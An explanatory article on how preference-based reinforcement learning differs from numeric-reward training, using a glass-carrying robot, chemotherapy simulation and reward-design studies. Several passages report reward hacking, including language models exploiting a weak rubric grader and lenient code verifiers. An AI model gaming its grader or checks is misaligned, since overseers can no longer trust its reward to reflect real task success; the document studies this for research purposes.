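# Preference-Based and Reward-Based Reinforcement Learning: How the Training Loop and the Human Role Differ

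## How reinforcement learning works with a numeric reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, gets feedback on the results, and shifts its behaviour towards what the feedback favours. In the standard form, the feedback is a number, called the reward, that comes from a rule a person wrote before training began. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person, or a substitute for one, compares pieces of behaviour and picks the better one, and these choices guide the training instead of a number. The preference-based form uses most of the same terms as the numeric form and many of the same methods.

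### Agent, environment and the Markov decision process

The system that chooses actions is the *agent*, and everything it interacts with is the *environment*. For a robot that has to carry a full glass of water across a room to a table, the agent is the control program that picks the next movement. The environment includes the room, the glass, the water, and the robot's own motors and joints. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* counts whatever the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. By that rule, the reward is also outside the agent, even if a circuit inside the robot computes it. The reward defines the task, so an agent that could rewrite it would have no fixed task to learn.

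The agent and the environment interact in discrete steps. At each step, the agent receives the current *state*, a description of the situation, and chooses an *action*. The environment then returns a reward and a new state. For the robot, the state might consist of the distance to the table and whether the glass is still full, and the available actions might be a careful step and a quick one. The agent's *policy* is the rule that gives its action, or the probability of each action, in every state. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions that results when the agent follows its policy for a while.

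A *Markov decision process* packs all this into one mathematical object. *Bellman operator convergence enhancements in reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025) defines it as a tuple of five items:

- the set of states, S;
- the set of actions, A;
- the transition function p(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s;
- the reward function r, which gives the number that follows an action in a state (in some versions the number also depends on the state the agent lands in);
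- the discount factor γ, a number that fixes how much later rewards count.

"Markov" refers to a condition on the first of these. The present state and action alone must determine the probabilities of what comes next. The textbook chapter treats this as a requirement on the state description rather than a claim about how the world works. The state has to include everything about the past that still matters. Suppose the robot loses points for a spill only once, when water first leaves the glass. Then the state must record whether water has already spilled. If it recorded only the distance to the table, the same quick step from the same spot would sometimes incur the penalty and sometimes not, for reasons the state leaves out.

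### Return: from single rewards to whole trajectories

A reward scores one step. The *return* scores a trajectory, and in the simplest case it is just the sum of the rewards along the way. The discount factor enters when later rewards should weigh less than early ones:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. As γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as the next one. Discounting also makes it possible to rank agents by return in a task that never ends. Without it, an agent that earns 1 at every step and an agent that earns 2 would both have an infinite return. With γ below 1, the first agent's return is finite, at 1/(1 − γ). Attempts that have a natural end, such as a trip to the table, are called *episodes*. With episodes, γ can equal 1, which makes the return a plain sum of the rewards.

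Chance complicates matters. The floor may be slippery, or the policy may itself choose at random, so a single policy can produce many different trajectories with different returns. Standard reinforcement learning therefore judges a policy by its average, the *expected return*. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write it, for an agent that starts in state s and follows policy π, as

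$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\; a_t = \pi(s_t)\right]$$

where the states s₁, s₂ and so on follow from the transition function. A policy is optimal if no other policy achieves a higher expected return from any state. Fürnkranz and colleagues point out how much compression this involves: each trajectory shrinks to a single number, and then the whole spread of numbers that a policy can produce shrinks to its mean. After those two reductions, comparing policies is a matter of comparing two numbers.

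### A robot with a full glass

Suppose the designer gives the robot a reward of −1 for every step, −5 for a spill, and −50 for dropping the glass. The episode ends when the robot reaches the table or the glass hits the floor, and γ is 1. Small negative rewards for each step are common. Fürnkranz and colleagues mention robots that receive a negative reward for every movement until they reach a goal state, and the textbook chapter describes a maze in which −1 per step encourages the agent to get out quickly. Three trajectories illustrate the effect of these rewards.

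| Trajectory | What happens | Steps | Spill or drop | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The robot walks carefully and arrives dry | 10 × (−1) | none | −10 |
| B | The robot hurries, spills some water and arrives | 4 × (−1) | −5 | −9 |
| C | The robot drops the glass on the third step | 3 × (−1) | −50 | −53 |

B has the highest return, by one point. Under these rewards, an agent that can reliably produce any of the three trajectories therefore learns B. It hurries and wets the floor because return is the only measure of its behaviour.

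The margin is small, so chance and discounting can each change which policy is better. If hurrying ended in C once in ten trips, the expected return of the hurrying policy would be 0.9 × (−9) + 0.1 × (−53) = −13.4, well below that of the careful policy. The two policies break even at one dropped glass in 44 trips. With discounting at γ = 0.9 and the spill on the first step, A's return is about −6.5 and B's is about −8.4, because discounting shrinks the penalties for A's many late steps and leaves the early spill at full weight.

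### The training loop

The agent does not start out with a table of trajectories and their returns. It has to find good behaviour through a cycle that, in outline, looks like this:

1. The agent acts under its current policy.
2. After each action it receives a reward and the next state.
3. From these rewards the learning algorithm estimates how good the states, or the actions in them, are in the long run.
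4. The algorithm changes the policy so that it favours the actions with the better estimates.
5. The agent acts under the new policy, and the cycle starts again.

The cycle stops when the policy no longer changes, or when the designer runs out of time or money.

The third step needs a notion of "good in the long run", and *value functions* supply it. The value of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows that policy, which is exactly the Vπ(s) above. An action value, usually written Q(s, a), is the return to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. Reward and value can point in opposite directions, since an action with a poor immediate reward may lead to a state from which everything goes well. What makes values practical to compute is that they fit together from one step to the next. The value of a state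 equals the expected reward of the next action plus the discounted value of the state that follows:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = r(s, \pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, V^{\pi}(s')$$

This is the Bellman equation for a policy that always picks the same action in a given state. An algorithm can use it to work backwards from the end of a task without listing every possible trajectory.

*Policy iteration* is the classic way to use values to improve a policy. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes it as an alternation between two operations. Policy evaluation computes the value function of the current policy. Policy improvement then builds a greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest of those values in every state. The greedy policy is never worse than the old one, because if taking a different action once and then following the old policy increases the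 expected return, taking that action every time the agent is in that state does too. A finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies, so a sequence of strict improvements must end at an optimal policy. Value iteration skips the full evaluation of each policy and updates the value estimates directly until they converge.

Suppose the table is ten floor tiles from the robot. A careful step covers one tile, and a quick step covers up to three. The first quick step with a full glass spills some water, which lowers the level enough that later quick steps spill nothing. This example ignores movements that drop the glass, since the reward of −50 rules them out at once. The robot reaches the table in ten careful steps in trajectory A and in four quick steps in trajectory B.

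The initial policy always steps carefully. Evaluation gives each state a value of minus the number of tiles left, so the starting state has a value of −10. A careful step from there is worth −1 plus the next state's −9, or −10. A quick step is worth −13, made up of −1 for the step, −5 for the spill and −7 for the seven remaining tiles, which the current policy would still cross carefully after the spill. The policy therefore keeps the careful step at the start, but switches to quick steps in states where water has already spilled, because they are better there.

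The second evaluation takes that change into account, so being seven tiles from the table with a partly empty glass is now worth −3 instead of −7. A quick step at the start is therefore worth −1 − 5 − 3 = −9, which is better than −10, and the policy switches to hurrying. A third round brings no further improvement. The first quick step has an immediate reward of −6, compared with −1 for a careful one, so the algorithm could select it only after it had calculated how best to continue after a spill.

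This calculation assumed that the algorithm knows the transition function: how far each step goes and when water spills. Usually it does not, and it has to estimate values from experience. A Monte Carlo estimate is the average of the returns that actually followed each visit to a state. It needs complete episodes, and it converges on the true value as visits accumulate. A temporal-difference estimate does not wait for the end. After each step it moves the value of the previous state a small way, set by a step size α, towards the reward just received plus the current estimate for the new state:

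$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\right]$$

Learning from experience also requires the agent to *explore*, which means taking actions that are not the best by its current estimates. A robot that took only careful steps would never receive a reward for a quick one. Exploration produces trajectories like C during training.

Algorithms also differ in how they improve the policy. Some pick the greedy action in each state. Policy gradient methods instead represent the policy with parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, and adjust them slightly in the direction that raises expected return. Despite these differences, *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning* (2024) groups many reinforcement learning algorithms under *generalized policy iteration*, because they all alternate between some form of evaluation and some form of improvement.

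### Where the human stands

None of the five steps in the loop involves a person. The human contribution comes earlier, when a designer writes the reward function. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* illustrates this with a thought experiment in which Alice, the designer, wants Bob, the learning agent, to pursue a task. The paper separates how Alice thinks of the task from how she gives Bob an incentive to do it. Bob has access only to the incentive. In the glass example, Alice may care a great deal about a dry floor, but Bob receives only a reward of −5.

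The designer specifies what the agent should achieve, but not how. For chess, the textbook chapter suggests a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. For an office robot that collects empty cans, it suggests +1 per can and −3 whenever the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue the robot. By choosing these numbers, the designer decides that one rescue is as bad as three cans are good, and the agent will trade them off at that rate throughout training. This practice rests on what the chapter calls the *reward hypothesis*, the idea that any goal or purpose can be understood as maximising the expected sum of one numeric signal. The chapter's main defence of the hypothesis is that the approach has proved flexible across many applications.

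Once the designer has written the reward function, the robot may take a million steps in simulation and receive a million rewards without anyone watching, provided that the simulator, or a sensor on the real machine, can detect a spill. If the trained robot sloshes water across the room, the designer can change the numbers and train again, but during a training run all the feedback comes from the function. This feedback takes very little human effort, but someone has to choose in advance the few numbers that define the whole task. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) says that choosing them often takes a lot of prior knowledge about the particular task.

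## Why numeric rewards are hard to write

The case for training an agent on comparisons instead of a numeric reward rests on three premises:

1. For many tasks, a good numeric reward is hard to write.
2. Experts can compare pieces of behaviour more reliably than they can write a reward or assign numbers.
3. Comparisons carry enough information to find good behaviour.

The argument for replacing a numeric reward with expert comparisons needs three premises: a good reward is hard to write, experts compare trajectories well, and their answers contain everything the agent needs. If any of these is false, the argument fails. For example, if a designer can write a good reward in an afternoon, there is no reason to pay an expert to compare trajectories. The first premise concerns only designers and the rewards they write, so it can be judged without evidence about experts.

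The reward for the robot with the full glass consists of only three numbers, but it is hard to foresee the behaviour that follows from them. With a penalty of 5 for a spill, the hurried trajectory B returns −4 − 5 = −9 and beats the careful trajectory A, which returns −10. With a penalty of 7, B returns −4 − 7 = −11, so the agent learns A, even though the room, the glass and the designer's wishes are the same. Wirth and colleagues start from this sensitivity and trace the difficulty of writing rewards to four problems: reward hacking, reward shaping, outcomes that would need an infinite penalty, and unknown trade-offs.

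### Four problems with written rewards

*Reward hacking* means that an agent maximises its reward without doing the task the designer had in mind. Wirth and colleagues give the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner that receives a positive reward once all the dirt is gone. It detects dirt only through a camera, so it may cover the dirt up. Similarly, if a camera covers only part of the floor, the glass robot could hurry and spill outside the camera's view. That trip takes four steps and returns −4, which is better than either A or B, because the reward penalises only the spills that the camera registers.

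*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) documents reward hacking in language models whose reward comes from another AI model, which grades their answers to medical and science questions against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority vote of a reference panel in 76–82% of cases, and the strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, in 92%. Under the weak grader, the reward rose sharply in both subjects, while the panel's score for the same model improved much less and then levelled off. The reward alone would not have revealed this problem, because it rises both when answers improve and when the model exploits the grader's errors. Under the strong grader, the two scores stayed close together, though it made mistakes too. Of the credit it newly gave during training, 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science was wrong, but that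 share did not grow.

The second problem, *reward shaping*, arises because designers use the reward both to define the goal and to guide the agent towards it. Suppose the robot receives a reward only when it puts a full glass on the table. If it begins with random movements, it will almost never succeed, so it will have almost nothing to learn from. The designer therefore adds 3 points for every tile gained, on top of the −1 per step. A careful step forward now yields +2 and a step back yields −1, so each forward-and-back pair earns a point. Without a time limit, the robot does best by pacing back and forth forever. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, describe this as a common loophole, in which the agent moves in circles to collect points for progress and never reaches the goal.

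This example is easy to fix by also taking away 3 points for every tile the robot moves back from the table. Pacing then loses points, and every trip that reaches the table collects exactly 30 extra points, whatever the route. A's return becomes 20 and B's becomes 21, the same one-point gap as before. Some shaping methods guarantee that the extra points don't change the optimal policies. The guarantee depends on keeping the added points separate from the true reward, so the designer has to know which is which.

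*Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (Yu, Wu and Ke, 2025) replaces the handwritten reward with two kinds of test. Pass-fail tests define success, and numeric "indicative" tests guide the learning. A program compares trajectories by their test results, and the algorithm fits a reward to those comparisons, as in preference-based learning but without a human judge. On a standard set of simulated control tasks, this approach matched or outperformed handwritten rewards.

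The third problem is outcomes that the agent should avoid no matter what. The natural penalty for them is infinite, but Wirth and colleagues point out that this breaks the usual algorithms. If the penalty for dropping the glass were infinite, a policy that drops one glass in a million trips and a policy that drops every second glass would both have an expected return of minus infinity, so the agent would have no basis for choosing between them. The designer therefore picks a finite penalty, which implies a tolerated rate of accidents, though the designer probably didn't think of it as one. If the penalty is P points, hurrying has a higher expected return than careful walking as long as the robot drops fewer than one glass in P − 6 trips. For P = 50 this is the one in 44 from the earlier example, and for P = 500 it is one in 494. Raising the penalty makes accidents rarer under the best policy,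 but some rate is still tolerated.

Finally, most tasks have several aims, and one number has to combine them. In robot football, as Fürnkranz and colleagues note, a corner is better than a throw-in and worse than a goal, but it is difficult to say by how much. The same problem arises in drug dosing. *Precision Dosing in Presence of Multiobjective Therapies* describes a reward for treating a blood disorder, where the doses should keep three blood measurements in range. For each measurement, the designers gave a weight of 10 to its level at the end of a treatment cycle, and weights of 7 and 5 to two other terms. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so a cycle can score at most 66 points. A cycle with severe toxicity scores 0, but good scores in other cycles can offset that loss.

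*Optimal Fractionation Scheduling for Radiotherapy Treatments with Reinforcement Learning* uses a shorter formula, taken over from earlier work:

$$r_k = -\frac{d_k}{400} + \frac{c_k - 5h_k}{100{,}000}$$

Here d is the radiation dose in grays, c the number of cancer cells killed and h the number of healthy cells killed. One dead healthy cell offsets five dead cancer cells, and each gray of radiation offsets 250 dead cancer cells. These ratios may be sensible, but an oncologist's wish to destroy the tumour and spare healthy tissue does not determine them, and different ratios could lead to a different schedule.

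### The cancer-treatment simulation

Fürnkranz and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn to treat cancer without numbers of this kind. They took over a simulated chemotherapy trial that Zhao et al. had published in 2009 with a numeric reward. The simulation does not represent any particular cancer. It tracks a patient's tumour size Y and toxicity X, the harm done by the drug, over six months. Each month the agent chooses a dose D between 0 and 1, and the two quantities change by

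$$\Delta Y_t = \left[0.15\,\max(X_t, X_0) - 1.2\,(D_t - 0.5)\right]\cdot \mathbf{1}(Y_t > 0)$$

$$\Delta X_t = 0.1\,\max(Y_t, Y_0) + 1.2\,(D_t - 0.5)$$

The last factor in the first line means that a tumour that has shrunk to zero does not return. For a patient with a tumour of size 1.5 and a toxicity of 0.5, a month at the full dose shrinks the tumour to about 0.98 and raises toxicity to 1.25. A month at a dose of 0.1 instead lets the tumour grow to about 2.06 and lowers toxicity to 0.17. The risk of death depends on the sum of the two values, through the hazard rate exp(−4 + Y + X), so the agent has to trade one against the other. If the sum stays at 2 for a month, the patient has a 13% chance of dying in that month. If it stays at 4, the chance is 63%.

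Zhao et al.'s reward has three parts, for survival, toxicity and tumour size. It includes −60 for a death and +15 for a cure. Considering only these two figures, one death cancels out four cures. Zhao et al. justified the −60 by noting that survival is the main outcome in most late-stage clinical trials, which explains why the penalty is large but not why it is 60. Fürnkranz and colleagues counted four thresholds and eight scores that the full reward needs, and Zhao et al. observed that these values strongly influence the results.

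Fürnkranz and colleagues replaced all twelve values with a rule for comparing two six-month treatments:

- If the patient survives one treatment and dies under the other, the one with the survivor is better.
- If the patient dies under both, the two are incomparable.
- If the patient survives both, one treatment is at least as good as the other when its highest toxicity over the six months is no higher and its final tumour is no larger. If each treatment wins on one of these counts, they are incomparable.

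For training, the researchers simulated 1,000 patients with random starting values between 0 and 2, and allowed four doses: 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. To compare two doses in a given state, the program generated ten pairs of trajectories, applied the rule to each pair, and recorded a preference only if one dose won significantly more often. An algorithm that learns to rank actions turned these preferences into a dosing policy.

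The researchers then tested the policy on 200 new simulated patients, against four policies that always give the same dose and one that picks doses at random. For each policy, they averaged the patients' highest toxicity and final tumour size. No policy was better than another on both measures. Some mixture of the constant-dose policies, such as drawing lots to decide which patient gets which dose, beats random dosing on both measures, but no mixture beats the learned policy on both. The researchers also ranked the policies by each patient's probability of surviving the whole treatment. The learned policy had a lower death rate than the others, and the researchers report the differences as statistically significant at the 5% level.

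The researchers compared their policy with constant doses, as Zhao et al. had done, but not with the policy that Zhao et al. had trained on the numeric reward. The experiment shows that an agent can learn a reasonable treatment policy without a numeric penalty for death, but it leaves open whether the penalty had made the earlier policy worse. The preferences came from a rule that the researchers wrote, not from a doctor comparing treatments. The rule used quantities that the simulator reported exactly. Writing it also took decisions, such as counting the highest toxicity instead of the average. The researchers did not have to decide how much toxicity a smaller tumour would justify, because the rule leaves the difficult pairs incomparable.

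Even without the number −60, the agent can still accept some risk of death in exchange for better results elsewhere, at a rate that nobody chose. Within a pair of trajectories, a death always loses to a survival, but the program counts every win equally when it adds up the ten pairs. A dose that wins nine pairs on toxicity and tumour size and loses the tenth because the patient dies would still be preferred.

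### How people design rewards in practice

These examples show how a reward can go wrong. Two studies of designers at work suggest that rewards often do go wrong.

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to autonomous driving, and examined ten of them in detail. They judged that 13 of the 19 used shaping, which adds hints about how to drive to the reward, such as points for staying near the centre of the lane or a penalty for changing lanes. Both hints can be wrong. For example, a driver should change lanes to keep away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of the 13 were among the ten examined in detail, and none of those eight explained which part of the reward was shaping or discussed whether it was safe.

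The review then compared two cars, one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. Nine of the ten detailed papers gave enough information to calculate both returns, and in seven of them the car that crashed scored higher. This can happen when a car gets points for progress. With one point per metre and a penalty of 1,000 for a collision, a car that crashes after two kilometres gets 1,000 points, while the parked car gets none.

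Knox and colleagues also calculated how often a car could crash before each reward would favour leaving it parked, the same calculation that gave the one-in-44 rate for the robot. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would favour driving over staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. One of the nine came from a racing game, where this comparison is unfair. Mild penalties can also be defended on practical grounds, because an agent that still drives badly may learn to stay put if crashes are penalised too heavily early in training. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start with a small penalty and raise it to the true value as the driving improves. Eight teams described their design process to them, and none had followed such a principle. All eight had adjusted the reward by trial and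 error until the car behaved well.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied how people write rewards in a controlled experiment. They gave 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, an hour each to train an agent in a small grid world. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and thirst returns at random. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A simple correct reward is 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise.

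More than half of the participants (53%) submitted a reward that failed to encode the task. In an easy layout, with food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of participants got the right behaviour, but only 47% did when food and water were in opposite corners. Almost all participants (97%) added shaping, although the available algorithms could all learn without it.

The recordings show how participants made these mistakes. Most (83%) ranked the four situations from best to worst and gave each a number to match. One reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and relieving thirst mattered more than relieving hunger. The resulting reward gave 0.3 points for every step spent hungry but not thirsty, so an agent that maximises it stands at the water and drinks forever. The ranking was sensible for single moments, but the agent maximises the sum of rewards over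 a trajectory, which only 30% of participants mentioned in any form.

Trial and error also fitted the rewards to the algorithm used to test them. Of 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that performed clearly better than the one they submitted under at least one standard algorithm. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards for the same grid world and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. When they repeated the training with a different discount factor or learning rate, the new ranking barely correlated with the old (0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means identical order). These results come from one artificial task, though, and an hour is little time to design a reward that a team might refine over weeks.

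With the glass robot, whether a penalty works depends on the room's layout. Suppose the designer sees the robot hurry, raises the spill penalty from 5 to 7, sees it walk carefully, and stops there. In a room where the table is 20 tiles away, careful walking takes 20 steps and returns −20. Hurrying takes seven steps, spills once and returns −14, so the robot hurries again. This is correct behaviour if the designer thought a spill was as bad as seven lost steps, but if the designer wanted a dry floor and picked 7 because it worked, the reward has failed in the first new room. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, conclude from cases like this that an agent should treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, gathered in the situations the designer had in mind, and should act cautiously in new ones.

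In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) asked people without AI expertise to direct simulated robots and a self-driving car by writing either goals, which listed the facts that should be true at the end, or rewards, which were tables of scores. Participants first watched a video of the behaviour they were to produce. The researchers expected goals to be easier. In the main experiment, with 15 participants, 47% of the rewards were correct, compared with 18% of the goals, largely because people listed facts in their goals that held only partway through, such as the robot holding a suitcase it later puts down. In two follow-up versions, which changed the videos or the task, roughly two-thirds of the specifications were correct with either method. Writing rewards took about 80% longer than writing goals, and participants rated it as more demanding.

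So lay people are better at writing rewards than the literature tends to assume. But 53% of their rewards in the main experiment and a third in the follow-ups were wrong, even though the tasks had only six or seven facts, four or five actions and no element of chance. The study compared rewards with goals, and its participants did not compare trajectories. It weakens the claim that rewards are especially hard to write, but not the claim that people often write them badly.

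People can still write rewards themselves and use comparisons to find the mistakes before training begins. The parked-car test uses a comparison to check a written reward. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) develops this idea into a metric that measures how closely a reward agrees with a person's preferences over the behaviour of different policies. The metric is only as good as those preferences, as the paper acknowledges.

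### Tasks where a program can check success

For some tasks, numeric rewards are not hard to write. Sometimes the environment supplies the number. Fürnkranz and colleagues mention the waiting time of passengers in lift control and the distance covered by a robot learning to walk. In other tasks, the agent either succeeds or fails, and a program can check which.

Language models now learn mathematics and programming largely from tasks of the second kind, through *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model receives a problem and writes a solution. A program then checks the final answer against the known one or, for code, runs the solution on a set of tests. The reward is typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and training makes the kinds of solution that passed more likely. The cycle repeats with new problems, and no person has to read the solutions. According to *Optimistic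 Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), this method has driven the recent progress of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

A pass-or-fail reward avoids three of the four problems. It has a single criterion, so there are no competing aims to weigh. It contains no hints that could lead the model astray, and no outcome is catastrophic enough to call for an infinite penalty. But a failed solution earns nothing however close it came, so training has nothing to reinforce if every attempt fails. The method therefore needs a model that already solves some of the training problems.

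Reward hacking remains possible if the check is weaker than the task. Code can pass every test and still be wrong on inputs that the tests do not cover. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* measured the damage using an exact checker as the standard and seven weaker versions, each with a fault at one stage of the checking. The faults imitate shortcuts that people take in practice, such as checking only the outcome, using outdated rules, or leaving the judgement to a language model. Training on one lenient version, which replaced the full check with an easier test, produced a lower true reward than training on the exact check in every repetition of the experiment, and the loss was statistically significant in most of them. A second lenient checker, built differently, led to even worse exploitation.

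The pattern of a checker's errors may matter more than how often it errs. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* cites work suggesting that training can tolerate noisy checkers, and other work in which systematic errors had effects that the error rate did not predict. This is probably because random errors favour no particular behaviour and partly average out over many attempts, while a systematic error rewards the same wrong behaviour every time, so the model can learn to produce it. The weak grader of medical and science answers fits this explanation, since its errors must have been regular enough for the model to exploit.

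The glass robot could have a verifiable reward too. A scale on the table could return 1 if a full glass arrives within 15 steps and 0 otherwise. Trajectory A would pass, and B and C would fail. The designer would not have to decide how many steps a spill is worth. But the scale measures only the weight of the glass on arrival. If the robot should also keep its distance from people along the way, the designer needs either a sensor and a rule for how close is too close, or a person who has watched the trip and can judge it.

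## What a preference is and what can be compared

A person who has watched the robot carry the glass on two trips might answer that one trip was better, that both were equally good, or that they cannot be ranked because each was better in some way that matters. Fürnkranz and colleagues define all three answers through a single relation, "at least as good as":

- *Strict preference*: one trajectory is at least as good as the other, but not the reverse.
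- *Indifference*: each is at least as good as the other.
- *Incomparability*: neither is at least as good as the other.

An expert is indifferent between two careful trips that both take ten steps and keep the floor dry. The careful trajectory A and the hurried trajectory B are incomparable for an expert who cares about speed and a dry floor but has no way to weigh one against the other. The expert prefers neither trip in either case, but a small improvement changes that only under indifference. If one of the two equally good trips becomes a step shorter, the expert prefers it. Trajectory A would still be slower and drier than B after losing a step, so the two would remain incomparable.

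In a *total order*, every pair is comparable and the ranking is transitive, which means that if one trajectory is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, the first is at least as good as the third. Numeric returns always produce a total order, because any two numbers can be compared. B ranks first with a return of −9, A second with −10, and C, the dropped glass, last with −53. A *partial order* is also transitive but allows incomparable pairs. Suppose the expert considers a dropped glass worse than anything else, and otherwise compares trips on steps and spilled water separately. Then A and B both beat C, but neither beats the other. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning: A Preliminary Survey* (Wirth and Fürnkranz, 2013) notes that a partial order may have no single best element. The options that nothing else beats form its *Pareto front*, which here consists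 of A and B.

### A decision process without a reward

Wirth and colleagues adapt the Markov decision process to this kind of feedback. Their *Markov decision process with preferences* has six parts:

$$(S, A, \mu, \delta, \gamma, \rho)$$

The states S, the actions A, the transition function (here δ) and the discount factor γ are the same as before, and μ gives the probability of each starting state. The reward function is replaced by ρ, where ρ(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) is the probability that the expert prefers trajectory τ₁ to trajectory τ₂. A reward function takes one action in one state and returns a number, whereas ρ takes two whole trajectories. Wirth and Fürnkranz point out that because there are no rewards to discount, γ matters only if an algorithm assumes a hidden reward behind the preferences.

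The agent receives only a list of the expert's answers, each recording which of two trajectories the expert preferred, and has no access to ρ. If ρ(A ≻ B) is 0.8, an expert who compares A and B ten times will pick A about eight times.

There are two ways to read that 0.8. Wirth and colleagues use a probability because the expert can make mistakes, so the two answers for B would be errors. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, interpret it as the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers A, so a fifth of people would actually prefer the quick trip. If each answer comes from a different person, the list looks the same in both cases, but an agent should ignore errors, while it may have reason to take a minority into account.

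Many algorithms simplify the problem by assuming that every comparison has a strict winner, so that ρ(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = 1 − ρ(τ₂ ≻ τ₁). This excludes ties and incomparable pairs. Wirth and colleagues say that it implies a total order, but a total order requires transitivity, which the assumption does not guarantee. An expert could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with a probability of 0.6, and the two probabilities for each pair would still add up to 1.

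### Actions, states and trajectories

The expert does not have to compare whole trips. An *action preference* compares two actions in the same state, such as a careful step and a quick step with a full glass and ten tiles to go. A *state preference* compares two states, such as being five tiles from the table with a full glass and being there with a half-empty one. A *trajectory preference* compares two sequences of states and actions. Wirth and colleagues call trajectory preferences the most general kind, because the other two amount to comparisons of very short trajectories. For actions, the translation is simple:

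$$a_1 \succ_s a_2 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad (s, a_1) \succ (s, a_2)$$

For states it is harder, because a state on its own contains no action. In their 2013 survey, Wirth and Fürnkranz turned a state preference into a claim about every combination of actions: any action in the better state beats any action in the worse one. This is too strong if the actions include letting go of the glass, since letting go of a full glass is not better than carrying a half-empty one carefully to the table. In the 2017 survey, only the best action in the better state has to win:

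$$s_1 \succ s_2 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad (s_1, \pi^*(s_1)) \succ (s_2, a) \;\text{ for every action } a \text{ available in } s_2$$

This is more plausible, but it refers to the optimal policy π*, which is what the agent is trying to find.

Neither translation specifies how far ahead the expert looks. An expert who judges only the robot's first step would prefer a careful step to a quick one that spills water, while an expert who shares the designer's numbers and thinks ahead to the table would prefer the quick one. Wirth and colleagues argue that short-term answers are hard to use because they don't show how to trade a loss in one state against a gain in another. With long-term answers, the agent only has to take the preferred action in every state, but the expert has to foresee the consequences. Fürnkranz and colleagues avoided this problem in the chemotherapy simulation by deriving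 preferences between doses from comparisons of complete treatments.

Trajectories are usually comparable only if they start in the same state. A trip that begins four tiles from the table may look better than one that begins ten tiles away just because the distance is shorter. In 2017, Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could separate the effect of the starting state from the effect of the policy.

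### Good moves and good positions in chess

Chess annotations show that action and state preferences are different judgements. Commentators mark moves with one of six symbols, from "??" for a blunder to "!!" for an excellent move. A separate set of symbols for positions runs from a decisive advantage for White to a decisive advantage for Black, plus one for unclear positions. None of the symbols has a numeric value. A position marked "White has the upper hand" is better for White than one marked "White is better", but the symbols don't indicate how many more games White would win from it.

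Fürnkranz and colleagues discuss a chess game in which Black, already in a difficult position, makes a mistake by moving the queen on move 13. A pawn move, which the commentator marks as dubious, would have been somewhat better, though White would still have had the upper hand. Capturing a pawn with the knight would have been a blunder leading to a clearly lost position. The commentator therefore ranks the pawn move above the queen move and the queen move above the capture, even though White is better after all three.

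A move's mark depends on the other moves available in the same position. An excellent move may be the only one that avoids immediate defeat and still lead to a poor position. A bad move may miss a checkmate and still leave the player well ahead. An agent that treated every "!" as a sign of a good position would learn to seek out positions it can barely escape, and if it treated every good position as a sign that the last move was good, it would learn to keep missing checkmates.

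### From trajectories to policies

The agent has to learn a policy, and a policy can produce many different trajectories. With a numeric reward, the agent can compare policies by their expected returns. Without one, it has to compare the policies' probability distributions over trajectories, using only the expert's ranking of the trajectories. Wirth and Fürnkranz describe three rules for doing this.

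The strictest rule is *dominance*, under which one policy beats another only if every trajectory it can produce is better than every trajectory the other can produce. This works well when nothing is random, because each policy then produces one trajectory from a given start. When there is randomness, one policy rarely dominates another. If the careful robot drops the glass once in a million trips, its policy no longer dominates one that drops every second glass, because its worst trip is no better than the other policy's worst trip. If every policy tries every action with some probability, as it may while exploring, no policy dominates any other.

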